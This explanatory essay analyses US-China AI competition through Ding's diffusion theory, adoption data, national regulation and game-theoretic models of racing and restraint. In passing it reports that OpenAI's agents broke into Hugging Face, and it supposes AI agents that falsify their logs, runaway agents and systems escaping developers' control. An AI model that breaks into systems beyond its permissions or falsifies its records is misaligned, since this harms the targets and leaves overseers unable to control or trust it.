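Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book is about how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did, and is not a full explanation of why Britain became a great power. His history is a strong reason to doubt that the inventor of AGI would automatically win an economic contest, but a weaker reason to expect the best adopter to win, because AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that affect the outcome.

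### Ding's strategy for the United States

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) presents Ding's case for a national strategy to spread AI. He has described measures for doing this in several places, and most concern people rather than models.

The first is training outside elite universities. Ding told Kevin Wang in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) that governments should support other ways of learning AI engineering, such as community colleges and certificates. American community colleges mostly offer two-year courses and are cheaper than universities, so they could train people who aren't researchers, such as bookkeepers and factory technicians. Courses would be hard to keep up to date, because the tools change every few months.

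A second measure is direct help for small and medium-sized firms. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* lists it alongside more training sites and partnerships between government and business. Unlike a large bank, which can hire its own AI team, a company with 30 employees may not know what to buy and could lose a lot of money by guessing wrong.

Knowt's *The Innovation Fallacy*, a set of student notes on Ding's Foreign Affairs article, lists two other policies he favours. One is applied technology centres, where firms can test a new method before paying to install it. The other is full implementation of the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research. According to the notes, he thinks that no country has been able to monopolise a foundational technology, and that Washington therefore focuses too much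 on stopping leaks to China by refusing visas to graduate students or restricting chips.

The United States could build part of this on institutions it already has. Since 1914, its Cooperative Extension System has sent university advisers to teach farmers new methods. The National Science Foundation's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* suggests that this network could help spread AI, together with small-business centres, libraries and community colleges. The workshop's participants thought the best investment would be in the advisers, who currently lack the training and time to do this. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap* proposes also drawing on tens of thousands of struggling workers who grew up with digital technology and could show firms how to use AI tools.

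In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration agrees with part of this, naming slow adoption as a bottleneck. Ding compares the plan to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out", because he thinks the administration's other policies have harmed American adoption more than the plan can repair. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, adds that much of the American debate about "diffusion" is about chip exports and which country's AI foreigners buy. A government could succeed at both without helping American firms adopt AI.

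### Manufacturing and public trust

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to win the marathon he describes, because it has more institutions that can train ordinary AI engineers and closer links between industry and universities. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* pointed to China's limited use of earlier information technologies, its regulations and its shortage of skilled workers. In 2025 he still pointed out that many Chinese companies did not use cloud computing, which lets a firm use AI models without running its own machines.

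Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite Ding's theory with approval but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who is ahead. Writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they argue that China may lead by years in both the use of AI and public trust in it. They focus more on factories and infrastructure than on offices. China has about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States. Chinese firms can design and make a product in the same place, so they learn from each round of production. American firms find this harder because they have moved so much of their manufacturing to Asia. China also generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than the United States, the European Union and India combined.

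Some of their examples are better than others. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, which is clearly adoption on a large scale. But Agent Hospital, which they describe as a facility where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day, began as a simulation in which the patients were AI programs too. They also report that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models, but that is less than 1 percent of China's more than 35,000 hospitals.

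Robots are the most common evidence that China leads in adoption. By Kahl's figures, China installed more than eight times as many as the United States in 2024, but it also has about eight times as many manufacturing workers. If Klaassen and McDonald's workforce figures are right, Chinese factories installed about 2.9 robots per thousand workers that year and American factories about 2.7. China has the larger industry, but these figures do not show that a typical Chinese factory is adopting robots much faster than a typical American one. Many industrial robots also repeat a fixed movement and use no AI.

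Klaassen and McDonald's other argument is about trust. They cite a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that in recent decades many Chinese people have seen technology make payments, travel and medical care much easier, while many Americans associate it with insecure work and online gambling. They want the West to try "not to deploy fastest, but to deploy best", and they recommend outside testing of AI systems, a public say in how organisations use them, and substantial funding for workers who lose their jobs. They do not want Western governments to copy China's methods, which depend on weak protections for privacy and civil liberties.

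This is sensible advice, though they probably exaggerate how much adoption depends on trust. A clerk may dislike her employer's new AI system and still have to use it. Trust can also follow adoption, as people get used to a technology that works. Trust probably matters most when people can refuse, such as when a patient chooses a doctor or a town votes on a data centre.

### Adoption in the two countries

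Nobody has measured adoption in the same way in both countries. The best American figures come from the Census Bureau, which regularly surveys a large sample of firms. The best-known official Chinese count, by the China Internet Network Information Center, covers people instead.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau survey | About 18 percent in November 2025, 22 percent in July 2026 | Firms that recently used AI in any part of their business |
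| Figure in Klaassen and McDonald | 40 percent | American and European firms that have made AI part of their work |
| China Internet Network Information Center | 515 million in June 2025, 602 million in December 2025 | People in China who use generative AI, such as chatbots |
| Target in China's "AI Plus" plan | 70 percent by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 | Use of "intelligent" devices, AI agents and similar applications |

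The Chinese total for December, about 43 percent of the population, includes students who ask a chatbot for help with an essay, while the American Census figure of 22 percent does not. The two figures therefore don't show that adoption in China is twice as high.

The two figures for Western firms also differ by a factor of about two, likely in part because of firm size. The Census survey counts a restaurant with six employees and Walmart as one firm each, and most firms are small. A survey that covers mainly large companies will find far more adoption, and so will one that asks about any use rather than recent use. Before late 2025, the Census Bureau asked more narrowly whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and only about 10 percent said yes. Much of the increase from that figure to 22 percent in July 2026 came from the new question.

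None of these measures shows how much a firm gains from AI. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that found that 95 percent of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. The report relied on a fairly small sample, and many of the projects were new, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But under Ding's theory, we should expect poor early results, because most firms will have bought AI tools but not yet reorganized their work around them.

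China's government has gone further than the US government in setting targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Besides the targets in the table, the plan says that by 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". This fits with what Kyle Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than to achieve AGI.

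China's progress toward the 70 percent target is hard to measure because the plan does not define what the 70 percent is a share of. If a phone with an AI assistant counts as an intelligent device, ordinary phone sales could take China most of the way. The number of people using generative AI grew by 87 million in the second half of 2025, but it had grown faster in the first half, before the plan existed. A manufacturing plan that several ministries issued in January 2026 is easier to check because officials can count the results. It sets 2027 targets of 1,000 high-quality industrial AI agents and 500 typical uses for other firms to copy. However, China could reach 1,000 agents without many factories using them.

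Rithmire and Chen, in work summarised by the Harvard research institute D3, argue that American firms, in an economy built on services, use AI mainly to assist with office work, while China's priority is to put it into the physical economy. This difference helps explain why adoption in the two countries is hard to compare. The United States could be ahead in law firms and China in ports, and a single adoption rate for each country would not show that.

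### What makes this race different

Adoption does well on one of the questions introduced at the start, whether the effort is worth making if the rival does nothing. An American hospital that uses AI to find tumours earlier saves its patients' lives even if no Chinese hospital does the same. A country that trains more technicians benefits from them whatever its rival does. But people who think superintelligence is dangerous, and want it only because China might build it first, would have no reason to build it if China weren't going to.

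China can also gain from AI without the United States losing. If Chinese laboratories use AI to discover a cancer drug, American patients can take it. A richer China can buy more from other countries. Chinese factories that cut their costs with AI would charge less, which would help American shoppers but hurt American manufacturers. The United States as a whole could still gain, whereas Aschenbrenner argues that a country that loses the race to superintelligence loses everything.

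A country that falls behind on adoption can also recover. It can copy what worked abroad, as the United States once did by learning from British engineers, and train more people. Since no single month decides the result, a government can delay an unsafe system without feeling that it has given up the competition. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" because there is no finish line.

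### Armies, accidents and jobs

The main problem with this reassuring picture is that economic growth eventually brings military power, which is Ding's own reason for caring about adoption. If better adoption made China's economy grow one percentage point faster each year, after 30 years the economy would be about 35 percent larger than it otherwise would have been, and Beijing could spend 35 percent more on its armed forces without raising the military's share of the economy. An American government that cares about relative gains, in Grieco's sense, would not welcome that even if Americans had also grown richer.

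Armed forces can also adopt AI directly, which takes many of the same skills as adopting it in the economy. An engineer who has taught robots to sort parcels could probably help an army sort ammunition. Ding said in 2025 that military adoption was still at a very early stage in the fields where the two countries are likely to use AI, and he expects it to be slow for the same reasons as in the economy. If he is right, each side would have years to see the other's progress and respond. Adoption is therefore a contest in the long run, but a much less frightening one than a race that a few months could decide.

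Wider adoption also puts AI into more places where it can fail. If 260 hospitals use models from one developer, a single flaw could affect patients in all of them. In the military, a failure could start a fight. Ding's example is a military drone that enters contested waters because of a fault or a hacker, without its commanders intending it.

Ding argues that the way armed forces buy software makes such accidents more likely. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, the soldiers or sailors who will use a system can't comment until engineers have finished most of it, when it is hard to change. The code may work as designed but have menus that confuse its users. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of which station was steering the ship, partly because they poorly understood its touch-screen system, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed. Ding recommends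 building early prototypes and letting operators try them. This would delay the first version but might well speed up adoption overall, since people are more willing to use a system that suits their work.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that a country's benefit from AI is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A count of firms using AI leaves out that harm. A country with 60 percent adoption and few serious failures could easily be better off than one with 80 percent adoption and many failures.

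A government cannot treat job losses as a side issue, because angry workers vote, strike and demand restrictions. Even if the country as a whole gets richer, the gains may go to shareholders while a 50-year-old translator loses her livelihood. Slow adoption gives people time to retrain or retire. A government that speeds up adoption to beat its rival takes away some of that time, and may provoke the resistance that Klaassen and McDonald warn about.

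A government that encourages adoption may also speed up the race to superintelligence, which it hoped to avoid. When firms across the economy pay for AI, much of the money goes to the companies that build frontier models, and those companies can spend it on larger data centres and more capable systems. The government could limit this effect by favouring smaller, specialised models, which are enough for many factories, or by regulating frontier development separately.

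### AI that can do whole jobs

The most serious challenge to Ding's theory is that AI, unlike electricity, might help firms adopt the technology. A sufficiently capable system might study a firm's work, suggest a better way to organise it, write the software and teach the staff. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems that a company could take on much as it would a remote employee. Hiring one would require far less change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, and the shortage of engineers that Ding worries about might disappear because AI would do their work.

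The contest would then depend less on training people and more on computing power, since a country could add skilled AI workers as fast as it could run them. That would favour the United States, which has far more AI chips. It would also make export controls much more important to the adoption race than Ding's history suggests.

Some people in the industry are too optimistic about what AI can do alone. Wang recalls being told at a party in San Francisco not to worry about the future of manufacturing, "because AI will solve it for us". Even if an AI engineer can design a factory in an afternoon, somebody still has to get permission to build it, connect it to the power grid and buy the machines. Even in an office, a firm has to decide which files an AI accountant may open and who is responsible when it makes a mistake. China's advantages in construction and machinery would matter more if AI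 made design easy, because the physical work would be the remaining bottleneck.

In the Census figures, adoption by American firms rose by about four percentage points in the eight months to July 2026. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031. That would be much faster than electricity spread, but it would still take years, even though AI models improved enormously over the same eight months. The figures may understate the change, since they count a firm that uses a chatbot once the same as one that has handed half its work to AI. An AI system that could do a whole job might spread much faster than the tools firms were using in 2026.

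This uncertainty affects some parts of an adoption strategy more than others. A two-year course in installing AI systems could be a poor investment if the systems soon install themselves. Power stations and liability rules for AI systems' mistakes would be useful whether AI spreads over five years or forty.

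## The case for competing over institutions

Some writers think that institutions will matter more than having the best model or adopting AI fastest. These institutions include liability rules and other laws, courts, regulators, welfare systems and companies' internal procedures. On this view, the country that benefits most will be the one that best absorbs the shocks AI causes, holds powerful people and companies to account, shares out the gains and corrects mistakes.

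Australia's Robodebt scandal shows how much harm a government can do when it is slow to correct mistakes. From 2015 the government used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year, so it often demanded money from people with irregular work who did not owe it. Hundreds of thousands of people received such demands before the government abandoned the method in 2019. A government whose officials listened to complaints could have fixed the same software within months.

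### Harris on social media

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that beating China to social media made America "radically weaker". In the interview, which GZERO Media (2025) published, he said the real race is over "who's better at applying and governing" technology.

Harris blames the incentives of social media companies, which sell advertising and so compete for people's attention. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he says this competition led to shorter attention spans, more extreme content and bitter partisanship. He fears that AI companies will repeat the mistake by giving consumers ever more advanced tools that damage their mental health and their ability to think critically.

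The example is good evidence that being first is not enough. Americans built the first big social networks, but TikTok belongs to a Chinese company. It is less clear that social media made America weaker. The platforms earned enormous profits, and nobody knows what American politics would look like without them. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used social media least. Chinese platforms also sell advertising and compete for attention, so Harris would need to show that China governed them better, not just that it censored them more.

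People have also used fear of China to argue against regulating technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, says that talk of an AI arms race has helped companies resist stronger regulation. If Harris is right about which contest matters, that talk has made America worse at it.

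### Jackson's pentathlon

Jackson, a researcher at RAND, argues that a country that is good at limiting AI accidents and recovering from them would do better in all five of the races that Kahl and Mitre counted. His argument does not depend on social media. The races, which he calls a "pentathlon," are developing AGI, using AI in the economy, using it in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, supplying it to the rest of the world, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.

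Jackson expects accidents however careful developers are. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that disasters are inevitable in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and people have little time to react. AI agents add parts that act very quickly and sometimes unpredictably. An agent that manages a factory's supplies might order thousands of a component instead of one, and the supplier's agent might buy the steel to make them before anyone noticed the mistake.

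A country that fails in one race can fall behind in the others. Jackson warns that if a government mishandled an AI accident, the backlash could set back its whole national effort. Accidents have set back other industries. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, and in 2014 it generated no nuclear power. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, China grounded the model two days before the United States did, and Chinese airlines did not fly it again until 2023. An accident with an American AI system in a hospital could similarly put off both American patients and foreign customers, and leave its developer with less money for the next model.

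Jackson also claims that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still end up ahead. He imagines a runner-up that starts later but whose accidents do 5 percent less damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner's accidents do damage of 90 a year. The winner gains 10 a year. The runner-up's accidents do damage of 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year, and if it starts three years late, its total gain overtakes the winner's in the tenth year. If the winner's accidents do damage of 102 a year, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1.

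This works only if accidents destroy almost as much value as AI creates. If the winner loses 20 to accidents, the runner-up's advantage is worth just 1 a year, and it would take 243 years to catch up. Jackson himself says these losses have been fairly modest so far. He also assumes they stay constant, although the winner would have good reason to learn from its accidents. And he sets aside futures in which the first country gains a massive and lasting advantage, so he does not answer Aschenbrenner, who expects such a future.

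Most of what Jackson proposes is worth doing anyway. Companies could cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, and power companies could keep manual controls. Data centre operators could develop ways to switch off one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down everyone else's. These measures help even when nobody yet knows whether an accident, a criminal or a foreign government caused the trouble. But a company may not bother with them if a careless supplier can still bring it down. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers at other companies. Jackson thinks liability rules, insurance and government leadership could help. He finds that neither America's AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing such risks as a major source of national advantage.

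AI could cause economic and political shocks as well as accidents. *Infinite Potential* describes 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and others responded to an imagined crisis caused by AGI. Players in nearly every game warned that people could lose their jobs faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could cope. Income tax revenue would then fall just as the government needed to spend more. Players also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no easy way to handle China, because adopting AI faster could cause more unrest at home, while adopting it more slowly could mean losing ground abroad. The two-hour games are not forecasts, but they showed that even experienced people ran out of ways to respond.

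### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar thinking to the danger of war. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, especially a ruinous war with China, whichever country is ahead. Their strategy is not a plan to reach AGI first or to slow down. In the RAND interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the transition to shooting the rapids. A government cannot see far ahead and has little control over how fast the river flows, so much of its job is to keep the boat upright.

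The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their nuclear forces, so each had a reason to launch quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both had enough weapons that would survive an attack, so they could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want to give leaders the same confidence about AI. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and get better at countering new AI-enabled weapons.

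Suppose American intelligence reported that a Chinese laboratory was months away from AGI. A president who thought AGI would leave the country defenceless might order an attack on the laboratory. One who was confident the power grid and nuclear forces would keep working could wait to verify the report. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining this kind of resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war such as those in MAIM.

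Rideout is attractive because the United States can start on it without China's agreement, and because it makes sense whether AGI arrives in three years or thirty. But nobody knows what kind of attack to prepare for with AGI, whereas the nuclear planners of the 1960s knew what their forces had to survive. Some of the preparations could also alarm Beijing. A defence that could stop China's newest missiles, unlike backup power for a data centre, might look like preparation for a first strike. Because the strategy is mainly about relations between governments, it also does little to stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

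### Competition by example

A well-governed country might also gain influence because others copy it. Drexel's AI Frontiers essay *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) describes three ways the rivalry could decide whose values AI spreads. Under "breakaway dominance", one country wins the technology race and its values spread with its power. Drexel doubts that either country will keep a big enough lead for this. Under "encoded values", each country's products carry its values abroad. Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", so a Chinese chatbot used in a foreign school may give students the Communist Party's account of history. Under "emergent control regimes", rivals gradually build shared rules, and whoever shapes the rules gains influence.

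Competition by example is closest to the second model, but nobody has to buy anything. A government can copy a rule because it has seen the rule work. The United States began insuring bank deposits in 1933, after thousands of banks failed. More than 100 countries now do the same, including China, which started in 2015.

Drexel's account of the internet suggests that products alone are a poor way to spread values. American engineers built the internet to resist central control, and the Chinese government turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship. He thinks Washington has no clear idea of what democratic AI should be for, and proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to develop one. Such a body might help, but foreign governments would probably learn more from an American welfare office that used AI and treated people fairly than from its report.

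China is already campaigning for this kind of influence. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic push that included a United Nations meeting in May. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand came to Shanghai in July for China's main AI conference, and argues that Trump's indifference to allies left a gap for China to fill. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) contrasts Washington's market-driven approach with China's promise of open, accessible and safe AI. But countries that attend China's conference won't necessarily copy its laws, since a poor country may want cheap Chinese models and have no interest in Chinese regulation.

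### The rules in each country

By late 2026, China had several binding national rules on AI services. The United States relied more on state laws, the president's existing powers and companies' promises.

| Country | Measure | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI rules, 2023 | Make public services that could sway opinion pass a security assessment and register; set limits on content | Binding |
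| China | Labelling rules, 2025 | Require labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Binding |
| China | Rules on humanlike AI, July 2026 | Regulate services that imitate human interaction | Binding |
| United States | Laws in California, Illinois and New York | Make leading developers disclose how they test for catastrophic risks | Binding, under state law |
| United States | Export controls on AI models | Let officials decide who may use some of the strongest models | Binding |
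| United States | White House accord, September 2026 | Commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

California's law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The White House accord has no legal penalties, though Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An executive order also provides for classified tests of AI models and gives some organisations "trusted partner" status. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that this status has no established criteria.

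The American and Chinese systems may be getting more alike. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the American use of export controls a de facto licensing regime. He reports that China is moving towards a similar regime, which would require companies to keep their most capable models closed and offer them only to approved users. China could adapt the system it already uses to review AI-generated content before release.

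There is little evidence that either set of rules makes people safer. Chinese companies do change their products to comply. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents as the July rules approached, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). But compliance doesn't show that users are better off. DeepSeek released R1-0528, the model whose weak safeguards worried Knight and Singer, almost two years after the generative AI rules took effect. Those rules mainly cover services for the Chinese public, so they do little about what someone abroad does with a downloaded model.

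California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It mainly requires companies to explain their precautions, not to take specific ones, so the break-in does not prove that the law failed. OpenAI and METR later published detailed reports that other developers can learn from, but they might have published them even without a law. The White House accord is too recent to judge.

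Counting accidents would not settle which country is doing better. American companies, researchers and journalists publicise many AI failures. If few come to light in China, that could mean either that Chinese rules work or that people there do not report failures.

### When a rival copies what works

If the United States found a reliable way to stop runaway agents and China copied it, Americans would be safer too. Such copying is plausible, since China's 2021 privacy law borrowed heavily from the European Union's. Good institutions may also make agreements easier. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a government that cannot monitor its own AI companies cannot prove it is keeping a promise to restrain them. A register of large data centres, created for domestic reasons, could later help reassure a rival.

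This makes institutions an odd thing to race over, since the country that develops better ones cannot keep them to itself for long and often would not want to. An American official who worries about relative gains might object that a better-governed China would also be stronger, but that is a poor reason to govern America badly or to hide safety procedures that protect both countries.

Some institutions are much harder to copy than others. A Chinese ministry could adopt an American form for reporting accidents, but not a newspaper free to embarrass officials who ignored the reports. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. A Chinese engineer who discovered a dangerous flaw in an important AI system might hesitate to report it for fear of similar treatment. The Party may accept slower correction of mistakes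 in exchange for political control, and consider that control a success.

A US administration that thinks regulation is the main threat to American AI will count each rule it prevents as a victory, even if the rule would have caught a serious fault. It would be more useful to compare how quickly each country detects and stops AI accidents, how often the same kind of accident happens again, and whether people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones that pay as much. Neither government publishes the figures needed for this comparison.

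### Force and speed

Good government does not protect a country from a much stronger enemy. Denmark surrendered within hours when Germany invaded in 1940, and not because Germany had better institutions. If superintelligence gave China a decisive advantage, American courts and unemployment insurance would not save the United States. Rideout partly addresses this because it includes military preparations. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a country could safely concentrate on governing AI well, but only because of that deterrence.

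Institutions also change more slowly than AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. After ChatGPT came out in between, lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. If AI systems take over much of AI research, three years could be far too long. Harris wants "self-improving governance", according to The Singju Post (2026), but that would be hard to design.

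An institution that takes years to build can still act quickly once it exists. After the stock market crash of 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. These halted trading four times in March 2020 without waiting for Congress to act. RAND similarly recommends that legislators authorise emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses cross a threshold. Automatic triggers could work well for dangers that people can already measure. They would be less useful against AI agents that falsify their logs, because the logs might never show that a threshold had been crossed.

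## Whether restraint serves each side's own interest

If the United States slowed its work towards superintelligence, it might be making a sacrifice for others, or it might be doing what was best for Americans. Game theorists try to tell which by giving each possible result a number, called a payoff, and working out which choice earns a selfish government more. Their models leave out almost everything about real politics, but they show what a person has to believe to favour racing.

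Whether restraint serves each side's own interest depends partly on whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice, or a trust dilemma, in which holding back is better if the rival does the same. Even in a trust dilemma, a government needs enough confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself is the better choice. The confidence it needs might be 11 percent or 90 percent, and diplomats would find it much easier to establish 11 percent.

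### Safety, speed and knowing who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

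A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, so it has no reason to take risks. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues find that more enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and that adding teams usually does too. They also find that a race is safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their strangest result concerns what the teams know about each other. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

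| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 percent | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own capability | 33 percent | 19 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 23 percent | 67 percent |

If two teams are bitter enemies and know nothing about who is ahead, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 100 percent to 99 would win half a percentage point more often. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it would run a 1 percent risk of disaster, which cancels the gain, so both teams keep their safety at 100 percent.

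When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows what the runner-up would have to do to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. If it chose complete safety, a level of 1, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just under 0.6. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.4. The runner-up could then win only by taking no precautions, which would gain it nothing because disaster would be certain. The leader wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a smaller lead, the leader cuts safety further and the chance of disaster rises.

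This result counts against having the United States and China inspect each other's laboratories. But in a draft paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) show that it depends on assuming that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. When luck matters more, it is often safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and cutting corners no longer guarantees a win.

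Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can too, the race becomes riskier, partly because the loser has usually taken fewer precautions and partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the other.

Secrecy can also make restraint harder to keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and going too fast could ruin both. The firms race for ever if the risk is low and never race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. This is consistent with the older model, in which the teams choose only once and have no agreement to keep. A government may be calmer if it does not know who is ahead, but not if it cannot tell whether its rival is cheating. Unfortunately, an inspector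 who counts the chips in a data centre to check for cheating also learns something about who is ahead.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, uses a simpler game about AGI. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The game assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI and that both governments agree about the benefits and the dangers.

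The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B from adopting it later. If neither country accelerates, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

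Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80, or 24.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 15 | Payoffs if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 69 for it, 21 for the other | 44 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 20 each |

When c is 15, a government does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When c is 40, it does better by keeping to the baseline if its rival does too, because 60 is more than 44. But if its rival accelerates, it should accelerate as well, because 20 is more than −4. To hold back, it has to be more than 60 percent confident that its rival will also hold back. That threshold is 24 divided by 40, and the same division works for any numbers in this model. If c were only slightly above 24, the government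 would need to be almost certain, and if c were 240, it would need to be only 10 percent confident.

In this model, a country whose rival accelerates always does better to accelerate too, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second hasty project raised c from 40 to 70, two accelerating countries would get −10 each, and either would do better to hold back alone and get −4. A second project would add little danger if the first superintelligence decided everyone's fate, but a lot if an accident in either country could spread to the other.

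Real governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. The two countries could agree to keep to the baseline and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. Cheating then helps only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. If the pace doesn't affect what each country earns in the meantime, their formula implies that the agreement can last if c is greater than the gain from accelerating multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With a gain of 24 and a 10 percent chance, c has to exceed only 2.4. A danger of 15 is therefore enough to sustain the agreement, though it was too small to prevent a race when the countries chose only once.

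A round is best thought of as the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Aschenbrenner objects that "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy, meaning that a cheat could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. If he is right, a cheat's chance of reaching superintelligence within a round is close to 100 percent, and the threat of retaliation is useless. Agreements are also harder to keep if the faster country earns more from better products before either side reaches superintelligence.

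*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, is more pessimistic. In Root's first game, the American and Chinese economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes things worse. Repeating the game also makes things worse, whereas repetition can help in the other RAND model. The threat of future punishment restrains a government only if it expects its rival to still be able to punish it, and a decisive weapon or a successful first strike could prevent that. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or systems with the wrong goals.

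### How much trust a trust dilemma needs

Katzke and Futerman think the risks of war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy make winning so unlikely, and racing so dangerous, that the contest is a trust dilemma. They illustrate this with the following payoffs for each government.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

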